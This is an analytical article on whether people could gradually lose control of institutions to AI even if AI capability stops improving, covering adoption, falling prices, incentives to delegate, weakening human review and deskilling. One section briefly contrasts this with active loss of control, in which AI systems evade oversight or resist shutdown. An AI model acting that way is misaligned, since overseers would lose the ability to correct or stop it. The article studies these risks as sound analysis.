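# Gradual disempowerment if AI stops improving: delegation, oversight and skill loss in institutions

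## The argument and its terms

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power by artificial intelligence (AI). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), assuming that AI keeps improving, if only in small steps, until it outcompetes people in almost every role. A related question is what would happen if AI stopped improving well before that.

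One argument is that people can lose control of their institutions without any AI system overpowering them, even if AI stops improving. Firms and governments would keep the systems they already had and hand them a few more decisions each year, until hardly anybody was in a position to decide otherwise. This is a reply to some people who would expect the danger to end when progress does. They reason that if the best AI system cannot overpower anyone in the year progress ends, and nothing better ever replaces it, it cannot overpower anyone ten years later either.

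Whether this reply works depends partly on what exactly has stopped.

### What counts as a plateau

A capability plateau is a lasting halt to improvement in what the best AI systems can do. Their price, their use and how organisations connect them to other software can still change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a lower price ($8 per million tokens of input, a token being a word or part of one) and output up to 30% faster than the previous version's. Fable 5.2 also had new abilities, but a release with only the lower price and higher speed would be consistent with a plateau and would still make some uses newly affordable.

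A plateau in AI capability is different from slow adoption, though people sometimes confuse the two. A hospital that still faxes its records in 2026 is evidence of how hospitals adopt technology, but it is very weak evidence of what the best models can do. People can also mistake growing use for growing capability, since use can climb steeply for years after capability has stopped improving.

A fall in investment is also different from a plateau. It could cause one, because developers are counting on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centres, but it might not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and some of those gains might continue on smaller budgets. A plateau could also arrive while investors were still spending, if developers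 ran short of data or energy.

A temporary pause in progress is the hardest of these to distinguish from a lasting stop. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale for comparing models over time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2. At the end of February 2024, the best available model was Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5. The margins of error on both scores are several points, so for practical purposes the index was flat for a year. Anyone who announced a plateau that winter could have cited the index as evidence but would have been wrong, because the top score had risen to 162.5 by June 2026.

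An observer could only tell a pause in AI progress from a plateau years afterwards. The argument about delegation avoids this problem by assuming that the halt is permanent. It needs some such assumption because people take years to lose a skill, and because renewed progress would bring back all the older worries about increasingly powerful machines.

### How high the halt comes

If AI stops improving, the level it has reached determines which systems organisations will have. Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. That puts the late-2026 frontier about 40 points above GPT-4, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and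 GPT-5.

If AI had stopped improving in 2023, the world would have had systems that answer questions and draft text, and a person would still have had to use their output to make a decision. A halt in late 2026 leaves agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, on their own, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 and its sister model with designing three working electronic devices from scratch and with formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Both companies are describing their own products, so their claims call for some caution, but no company was making claims like these for GPT-4.

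An organisation can of course delegate to a weak system, and badly. Still, the higher the plateau, the more whole tasks there are to hand over, and the fewer occasions on which a person has to touch the work at all. (A higher plateau might also help the other side, since people could use a capable system to check another system's decisions. How far that helps depends on whether anyone can still judge the checker.)

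### Whether AI has plateaued

AI had not stopped improving by the autumn of 2026, at least not in general. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Among models that do not, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, the average rise was closer to 15 points a year, and the October scores fit the same trend. If anything, progress had sped up, since Epoch AI also finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

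Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to work, though, because test designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and those tend to be tidier than the tasks people do for a living. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

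*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a small example of the same gap. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works, and none of the models met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

None of this amounts to a plateau. Naam's complaint is about the level and pace of progress, which can disappoint forecasters and still continue, as it does in OpenAI's figures. The estimate for tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46%, and the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. The level varies widely with the kind of work. It is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The halt is therefore an assumption about the future, though Bengio and colleagues consider a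 slowdown or plateau before 2030 plausible, along with steady progress and dramatic acceleration.

If progress had ended in November 2026, organisations would have had systems good enough to take over many tasks but, on Hong's evidence, not the whole job. That is some way short of the condition from which Kulveit and colleagues derive their worst outcomes.

### The argument in six premises

A reconstruction of the argument, with further progress taken out, goes like this:

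1. Adoption continues after capability stops. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through organisations together with the changes in work, rules and staffing that it requires, is unfinished on the day of the halt and carries on.
2. Competition and tight budgets push organisations to delegate more and review less. Delegation here means letting a system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. A reviewer's hours cost money, and a rival that cuts them can charge less.
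3. The review that remains often controls little. Under effective oversight a person can detect a wrong machine decision and change it, and does so often enough to affect results. Under nominal oversight a person is formally responsible but lacks the time, the knowledge or the power to change anything.
4. The skills that people need to check or replace the systems decay. This is deskilling: a person or an organisation loses an ability because a machine now does the practice that kept it up.
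5. Losses in separate institutions reinforce one another until people cannot steer them.
6. Nobody reverses the loss. It need not be irreversible in principle. Lock-in is enough, meaning a state that people could undo on paper but that is too costly, or takes too much coordination, for them to undo in practice.

The argument's conclusion is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore that influence. Under this definition, people could be alive and well off throughout.

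The middle premises form a loop that can run even if the software never changes. A reviewer who approves nearly everything gets little practice at finding errors, so after a few years she finds fewer of them. Her manager sees from the records that review almost never changes an outcome and gives her twice as many cases.

Sienicki and Sienicki have a piece of notation that makes this feature of the argument easy to see. They write C_AI for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The capability–control gap is the difference:

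G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

In the usual account of AI risk, the gap G widens because its first term grows faster than its second, C_control. If AI stops improving, the first term stays roughly constant, so G can widen only if C_control falls. Premises 2 to 4 amount to a claim that it would fall.

The word "roughly" is needed because an organisation can raise the consequences of an unchanged model's actions by giving it access to more accounts and more authority. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against reading much into the formula, since there is no agreed way to measure either term. The gap may widen and still leave an adequate margin of safety, or it may stay the same and have been unsafe all along.

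### Where the argument could break

The first four premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose, some years after AI stops improving, a benefits office buys a system to assess claims. The office's budget shrinks, so it gives each caseworker a few minutes per file, and the caseworkers approve what the system recommends. Ten years later, none of them can work out an entitlement by hand. Then a claimant sues over a wrong refusal, a court orders disclosure, and thousands of refusals turn out to be wrong. The legislature suspends the system. The office brings back retired assessors to train new ones, and for two or three years claims take months to settle.

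Such a decade would harm the office and harm the claimants much more, but it would not be disempowerment in the sense of the conclusion, because the court and the legislature could still find out what had happened and make the office change course. For premise 5 to hold, more would have to go wrong. For instance, the court might have come to rely on a similar system to sort and summarise its cases, and legislators might also be learning about the problem through software. For premise 6 to hold, the repair would have to fail, perhaps because no assessors were left to bring back, or because every office was waiting for another to go first.

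Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point in general terms. They describe a progression from the transfer of consequential authority to the erosion of human agency and then to the loss of realistic means of restoration, and they insist that each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone need not lead to that final loss, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

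The two halves of the argument also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the early premises in a single hospital or agency by checking whether its reviewers catch errors, or whether its staff can still do the work unaided. Premises 5 and 6 concern whole societies over decades. Evidence for the early premises makes the later ones worth taking seriously, but it can't replace evidence about how institutions affect each other or what people do once they notice the damage.

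### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, broad adoption undermines human control because people rely too much on AI to make decisions or carry out other important functions of society. The argument in six premises concerns the passive kind, and none of its steps involves an AI system that deceives anyone or has goals.

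A plateau affects active and passive loss of control very differently. For active loss of control, Bengio and colleagues consider whether a system has sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. If progress had ended that month, the systems' limited capabilities would have given some protection. By October the top score on Epoch AI's index had risen by about ten points, so the judgement doesn't necessarily apply to a halt at that later date. Passive loss of control doesn't require these capabilities. People also control the deployment environment, and after a halt they can still connect a system to more critical infrastructure and grant it wider permissions.

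Bengio and colleagues give the passive kind much less space. In their chapter on human autonomy, they report two arguments that are close to premises 4 and 5. The first is that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors and so erode institutional accountability. The second is that individual losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they crossed some threshold. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack empirical methods for detecting or measuring such effects in the aggregate.

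## How adoption continues after capability stops

Organisations would probably keep adopting AI after the models stopped improving, mainly because building a better model and getting people to use one are separate jobs. Different people do them, and getting people to use a model usually takes longer. If organisations adopted AI only because the models kept improving, a halt would freeze use roughly where it stood. Premise 1 would then be false, and the later premises would have little support.

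### The stages of diffusion

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention creates a new capability, such as a large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Diffusion comes last, and they split it into early adoption, when individuals learn what the product is good for, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to make use of it. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the spread of that tool among law firms. Adaptation might come years later, for instance when firms change how they train junior lawyers.

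A capability plateau stops invention, at least at the frontier, but the other stages can continue. Each has its own speed limit. People change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Changes to organisations and laws are harder to predict because many parties have to coordinate. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though better technology has been available for decades and the problems caused by the delay have become obvious.

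Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities race ahead, and they object when readers take their essay as a forecast that AI will hit a wall. This helps premise 1. If adoption doesn't speed up much when capability does, there is less reason to think it would stop when capability does. (They draw a more hopeful conclusion from the slowness, that people get many chances to shape how AI is used.)

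Adoption still depends partly on capability, because some organisations are waiting for a capability that doesn't exist yet. None of the six models in Hong's trial met the standard for an employee, so a firm that wants an AI employee would never get one if capability stopped improving. A plateau therefore limits adoption, and premise 1 is a claim about how much adoption can still grow before it reaches that limit.

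### Factory electrification

Electric power is the usual example of how long it can take to cover that distance. Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920 and reached about 78% in 1929, according to the historian Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

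Much of the delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine, so owners built on several floors and packed the machines close to the shaft. Many of the first owners to electrify swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in a single-storey building and stop one without stopping the rest. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, attributes part of the lag to old plants that still worked and weren't worth scrapping early.

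The case only partly supports premise 1, because motors improved, power networks grew and electricity became cheaper during those decades. It shows that a useful technology can take forty years to spread through factories, but not that adoption would have continued if engineers had stopped improving the motor in 1899. AI may also spread faster, since a firm can install software without putting up a new building. But job descriptions, records and lines of responsibility can also be hard to change, as factory floors were.

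### What can change when models do not

Most obviously, products can keep changing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that nearly a year after reasoning models were first released, hardly anyone was using them. Then GPT-5 arrived, which switched automatically between quick and slow answers, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically. GPT-5 was also a new model, but those users had already had access to reasoning and mostly hadn't selected it. Developers have also begun to help customers directly. OpenAI sends engineers to work with the equipment maker John Deere and with farmers on things like personalised advice about pesticides.

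Staff experience would accumulate too, perhaps faster than it does now. A claims assessor who has worked with the same system for three years knows which files it tends to get wrong. If her employer replaces the model every few months, part of that knowledge becomes outdated each time. Frequent replacement also complicates procurement, because a vendor may retire a system before an agency that needs two years to approve it has finished. With a frozen model, one agency could write the contract, security rules and training course, and others could copy them.

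After a halt, organisations would also have less reason to delay adoption, because they would no longer expect a better model soon. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why a customer would adopt a service today if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. Customers might still wait for lower prices, but some organisations could adopt sooner. Others could give up, especially those that keep a disappointing trial going because they expect the next model to fix it. It isn't clear which group is larger.

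The number of AI systems in use can also grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Data centres keep running after research stops, so a society could have many more copies of the same agent five years after the halt than when it began.

Some effects only appear once many organisations use the same systems. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is unchanged, so no employer would notice the difference by checking its own results.

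Effects like these are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can say what AI's social effects will look like in three to five years, even if only current capabilities spread. They mention AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers, and election manipulation by AI, which many people expected but which has not materialised. They also say that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology were very accurate, while his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. Knowing that the models will stay the same would only remove uncertainty about the technology, which forecasters already predict better than its social effects.

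### Prices at a fixed capability

Falling prices matter most for uses that are already possible but not worth paying for, such as having a capable system read every letter that a benefits office receives. Researchers typically measure the price of a fixed capability by choosing a test score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. In one Epoch AI series, the price of matching GPT-4 Turbo on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from $15.00 per million tokens in November 2023 to $0.18 in February 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

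Price per token can mislead, because many newer models use more tokens for each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the price of whole benchmark runs, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and roughly half as fast among all models. The rate also varied with the score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest.

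Epoch AI has since made a similar calculation that includes tokens per answer. Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought*, from September 2026, puts the fall in price at 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. In one example from the study, cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could answer a GPQA Diamond question, at a fixed standard of accuracy, for an average of $0.30. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna met the same standard for $0.0004.

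The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls more slowly the longer ago a model first reached it. In Emberson and Roodman's data, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. If AI stopped improving, models would reach no new levels, so within a couple of years all costs would be falling at the slower rate. That would still cut them to about a fifth in a year. Even the slower rate may be too high after a halt, though, because developers were releasing better models throughout the period the study covers.

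*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026, Oxford Internet Institute) finds much smaller falls in list prices across the market from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a given model fell by about 7% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), but it did not fall between January and July 2026.

An employer cares more about the price of a completed task than the price per token. Zhu published a result on the price per task in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November revision because the data are not enough to tell whether that price rose or fell. The revised paper multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it needs for a fixed set of tasks. Artificial Analysis supplied the token counts, which it had measured only once, in the summer of 2026.

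These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu averages over the models people could buy, including those that are poor value. Zhu's series on completed tasks covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's data, so it can't be used to test their result. A buyer who changed models every month might save close to the Epoch AI figure, but a hospital with a five-year contract for one model would probably save no more than Zhu's 7%.

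Zhu finds that the price falls came in the months when new models entered the market, while the prices of existing models barely moved. Premise 1 could still hold after a halt, because new models can lower prices without raising the frontier. The largest monthly fall, in September 2025, came mostly from GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, which are small, cheap versions of a larger model. Developers could keep releasing models like these after a halt, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output.

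Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year, and they attribute the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A halt in AI capability would probably affect the algorithmic part most, because much of the research behind it also produces better models.

An unchanged model can also become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and credited more efficient systems for running them. The cuts came three weeks after the models' launch, while OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). These are two models from one company, so they show that such cuts are possible but not how often they would happen. Gundlach and colleagues also find that running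 frontier models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, so the best systems at the time of a halt would start out expensive, and price cuts would be most welcome there.

### How far adoption has got

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In November 2025, 18% said they had, rising to 22% in July 2026. (These figures come from two August 2026 publications, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*.) Several years after ChatGPT appeared, more than three-quarters of American firms were therefore not using AI even by this loose measure.

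Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means that they have moved beyond trials in at least part of the business. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be adopting AI whether or not it pays, which would make premise 1 very robust. But they may instead be spending because they expect profits to follow, and a permanent halt in AI progress could make them less willing to keep waiting.

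As an illustration, suppose that adoption follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that many technologies have roughly followed, and that every firm eventually adopts. If p is the share of firms using AI and t is time in years, then

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

and the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount b every year. The log-odds are −1.52 at 18% and −1.27 at 22%. That is a rise of 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the curve gets there about 3.4 years after July 2026, near the end of 2029. It reaches 80% after about 7 years, in 2033.

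Those dates are too uncertain to serve as a forecast, because a logistic curve can always be fitted perfectly to two points, and small errors in the points change the dates considerably. If the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, which round to nearly the same figures, the curve would reach 50% after 2.6 years. With 18.5% and 21.5%, it would take 4.6 years. Two points also can't determine the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 50%, meaning that only half of all firms ever find a use for AI, fits the Census figures equally well, but it reaches 40% after about 3.2 years and never reaches 50%.

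A more serious problem is that both surveys took place while models were still improving, so extending the curve past a halt assumes what premise 1 is supposed to establish. If some of the new users came because models had just become good enough for them, growth would slow once models stopped improving. More firms might also abandon their projects. The Census share counts firms using AI at the time of the survey, so it would fall if more firms dropped AI than adopted it.

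The survey also measures only whether firms use AI, while the argument depends on how much they delegate to it. A café owner who asks a chatbot to reword the menu counts as one firm in the Census figure, and so does an insurer whose AI agents settle claims without human review. A country could reach 80% on this measure with people still making nearly every decision that matters, or stay at 30% while a few hundred large institutions delegated most of theirs.

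### How much the current models could change

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, wrote in *The Present Future* (Mollick, 4 November 2024) that even if AI development stopped that day, organisations would face years of change from integrating the systems they already had. Those systems were in the class of GPT-4. NAB Amplify quotes him as expecting another ten years of disruptive work on tools and industry uses after a halt, although he considers a halt the least likely of his four scenarios. If he was right about GPT-4, a halt in late 2026 would leave organisations with much more still to integrate.

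Some economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than about 0.66% over ten years. He starts from the finding that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and assumes that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks gives the 0.66%.

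Acemoglu's result depends on the range of tasks AI can do and the share of them worth automating, and both estimates come from evidence on older systems. If AI stopped improving at a higher level, the range of tasks would be wider, and falling costs after a halt could raise the share worth automating. Both would have to change a lot before the result looked like a transformed economy. An advantage of Acemoglu's method over Mollick's claim, which includes no figures, is that readers can see exactly which numbers would have to be wrong.

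Mollick and Acemoglu could both be right, because work can change a great deal without much growth in productivity. An insurer might rebuild its whole claims department around an AI system and cut its costs by only 2%. Its staff would say their work had been transformed, but the productivity statistics would barely move. The delegation argument depends far more on this kind of reorganisation than on productivity growth. Small savings do weaken the motive for going further, at least for an organisation that can safely ignore its rivals.

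## Why organisations keep delegating

Premise 2 holds only if organisations face continuing pressure to delegate more and review less, so that people's control keeps shrinking while the AI systems stay the same. If a firm automates a third of its decisions soon after the halt and then leaves things alone, that is a one-off adoption of technology, which premise 1 already covers.

### Where a single firm would stop

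A small model helps to show what could keep pushing. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a firm lets an AI system make a share d of its decisions, where d runs from 0 to 1, and saves s·d in staff costs. The system's error rate is e, and L is the loss from errors that the firm itself must pay for. The firm hands over its easiest decisions first, so each further decision is riskier than the last, and expected losses grow with the square of d. The firm's net gain is

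B(d) = s·d − e·L·d²/2

This gain peaks where one more delegated decision saves exactly as much as it can be expected to lose, which happens when s = e·L·d. The firm therefore stops at

d* = s/(e·L)

or delegates everything if s is larger than e·L. With s = 2 and e·L = 5, it delegates 40% of its decisions. If none of the numbers changed, it would still be delegating 40% twenty years later. Fixed capability would give a fixed stopping point, and premise 2 would be false.

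If cheaper computing raised s to 3, the firm would stop delegating at 60%, even though the system was no better. It would also stop at 60% if s stayed at 2 but new contract terms moved a third of the losses onto customers, reducing e·L to about 3.3. Pressure to delegate more therefore continues only while savings, liability or rivals' behaviour keeps changing.

Savings can't grow forever. They are the difference between what a person costs per decision and what the machine costs. If the person costs 3.2 and the machine 1.2, s is 2. If the machine became free, s would be 3.2 and the firm would stop at 64%. Falling prices could therefore add 24 percentage points and then nothing more, unless wages rose. (The machine's cost includes software integration and support, which probably fall more slowly than the price of computing, so the change could take many years.)

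The firm also has little reason to hurry to delegate more. When s rises from 2 to 3, its net gain doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 even if it delegates no additional decisions. Raising the share it delegates from 40% to 60% adds only another 0.1. A manager with other priorities might not bother, particularly if her firm is among the majority that have yet to see AI affect their profits.

The firm's estimate of the error rate can also fall, because fewer checks find fewer errors. If s is 3 and managers estimate e·L at 4 when it is actually 5, they will delegate 75% of decisions instead of 60%. This could keep delegation rising without any outside change, but only until the losses became too large to miss.

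### Ten firms and a shared harm

Competition strengthens the pressure to delegate. Suppose each of ten rival firms can save 3 units by cutting review, but each firm that does so causes 5 units of harm, spread equally across all ten. The harm might be customers losing trust in the whole industry, or a shortage of trained staff for every firm to hire. If only one firm cuts review, it saves 3 units and bears 0.5 units of harm, for a net gain of 2.5. If all ten do, each saves 3 units but bears 5 units of harm, for a net loss of 2.

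Foreseeing this doesn't help any single firm. If the other nine cut review and it refuses, it loses 4.5, compared with 2 if it cuts review too. Cutting review leaves it 2.5 better off whatever the others do.

Liability can reverse the choice. If each firm has to pay for 70% of the harm it causes, cutting review saves it 3 but costs it 3.5 in damages. Any share above 60% would be enough in this example. But firms decide based on the share they expect to pay. If only half of the victims discover what went wrong and win their claims, a firm under a 70% rule expects to pay for 35% of the harm, or 1.75, so it goes back to cutting review.

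Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a very similar problem, except that the shared harm is lost consumer demand. A number N of identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves s in wages, but the laid-off worker then spends less, which removes ℓ from the industry's revenue. The firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of that. Each further task is also harder to automate than the last, at a rate k. Each firm then automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the fraction that would maximise their joint profits is only (s − ℓ)/k. (Both formulas apply when the answers lie between 0 and 1.)

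In one of the paper's numerical examples, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, and each automated task costs the industry 35% of a wage in lost sales. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. A monopolist would automate the best amount, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. If there is no integration cost, firms automate everything once their number, N, exceeds ℓ/s, the industry's lost sales per automated task divided by the firm's saving. With the numbers from the ten-firm example, that threshold is 5/3, so two competing firms are enough.

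Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also compare remedies. Voluntary agreements fail because every firm does better by breaking them. A tax on profits doesn't change the choice, because it reduces the profits from automating and from not automating by the same proportion. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm that automating it does to others, removes the problem completely. In the ten-firm example, that tax would be 4.5.

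Their basic model does not require AI to keep improving. Firms respond to the arrival of a single new technology, over-automate once, and then stay at that level. The result is therefore useful for thinking about a plateau, but it only addresses how far firms automate, not whether they continue. The analogy with weak review also depends on who is harmed. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, most of the harm falls on the claimant and hardly any on other insurers. Even a monopolist would then have little reason to avoid weak review, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on liability.

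### Employees who stop checking

Pressure to delegate can also come from inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system, and how much effort to spend checking the result. The AI does not change. The employee knows exactly how reliable it is and has no bias towards trusting it, but the effort of checking falls on her, while her employer bears most of the loss from mistakes.

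If the employee succeeds with probability p_w, the AI with probability p_a, and she catches a fraction φ of the AI's errors and then redoes the task, a delegated task succeeds with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a)·φ·p_w

Their main numerical example uses 75% for the employee and 65% for the AI. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. Catching half of the errors raises it to 78%, and the break-even point is catching about 38%. (The formula leaves out false alarms, so real checkers would have to do somewhat better.)

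In the same example, another task might take the employee 3 units of effort. Handing it over unchecked saves her those 3 units, but the higher risk of failure lowers her expected payoff by 1.4. She gains 1.6 overall, so given her own payoffs she is right to delegate. Her employer loses 1.7 from the same decision, because it values success more and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

Huang and colleagues prove that employees in this position sort into three groups: those who do the work themselves, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A tiny change in an employee's skills can move her abruptly from one group to another. A small change in her workload or in the price of the system could do the same, so an office might look stable for years and then lose most of its checking quickly. When they add a penalty for heavy delegation, the shift becomes gradual,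 but the three groups remain.

The paper also shows how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the average time per case fell by about a third, but the share of cases the clinician got completely right also fell, from 44.7% to 39.5%. The AI alone got 36.8% completely right. Data from one clinician can't confirm the model, and the paper doesn't claim they do, but the pattern is what the model predicts for someone who checks the AI's output too little.

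An employer that can observe checking can respond by paying for it directly. In the model, such rewards increase the number of employees who delegate and check. The model has no competing firms and covers only a single period, so it can't show whether an employer would find the reward worth paying if a rival didn't pay one.

### How weak checking could persist

A model in which people copy whoever is doing well comes closer to the gradual process in premise 2. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide how often to check an AI product and developers who decide whether to pay for making it safe. When nearly every product is safe, a user who never checks does better than a careful one, by exactly the effort that checking takes. Others copy her, and checking becomes rare. A developer can then drop the safety work without losing customers, saving money and risking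 only a penalty.

The model has three possible long-run outcomes: users avoid unsafe products, users widely adopt unsafe products, or users widely adopt safe ones. The last requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checking easy enough for users to keep doing it occasionally. This process would continue if AI stopped improving, because developers could still release cheaper versions of old AI systems and spend less on testing them. However, penalties may work less well in practice than in the model, where an unsafe developer pays the penalty every time somebody uses the product, even if no user ever checks. Real regulators often depend on complaints, which would stop if users stopped checking.

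None of this explains why people couldn't simply go back. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, offers an explanation based on the economist Brian Arthur's work on technologies that stay dominant because everyone already uses them. If n is the level of adoption, the benefit to one user is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

Here P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r measures the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. Hila assumes that P falls beyond some level of adoption, because errors spread and people become worse at evaluating results. The benefit can still keep rising. Suppose C is 1, r is 10, and quality falls from 10 to 7 as adoption grows from 20% to 80%. The advantage of conforming rises from 2 to 8, so the total benefit rises from 12 to 15, and every user has a good reason to join even though the work gets 30% worse.

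The lock-in comes from r. A careful analyst who needs two days for a report is at a disadvantage once her clients and colleagues expect one in two hours, even if they would all prefer better reports. Hila thinks this state can break down when undetected errors pile up and buyers can no longer tell good work from bad. A stubborn minority of careful users may also prevent it from forming, or institutions may impose audits and disclosure rules that change the payoffs. The paper has no data, so the size of r in any real profession is unknown.

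*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Firms therefore find it profitable to deploy unverified AI on a growing set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Much of that growth comes from improvements in AI, which a plateau rules out. Cheaper computing could still enlarge the set for a while, and so could a rising cost of verification, which the paper expects if firms automate the junior work through which future experts learn. The paper recommends liability rules and insurance, for much the same reason that liability works in the ten-firm example.

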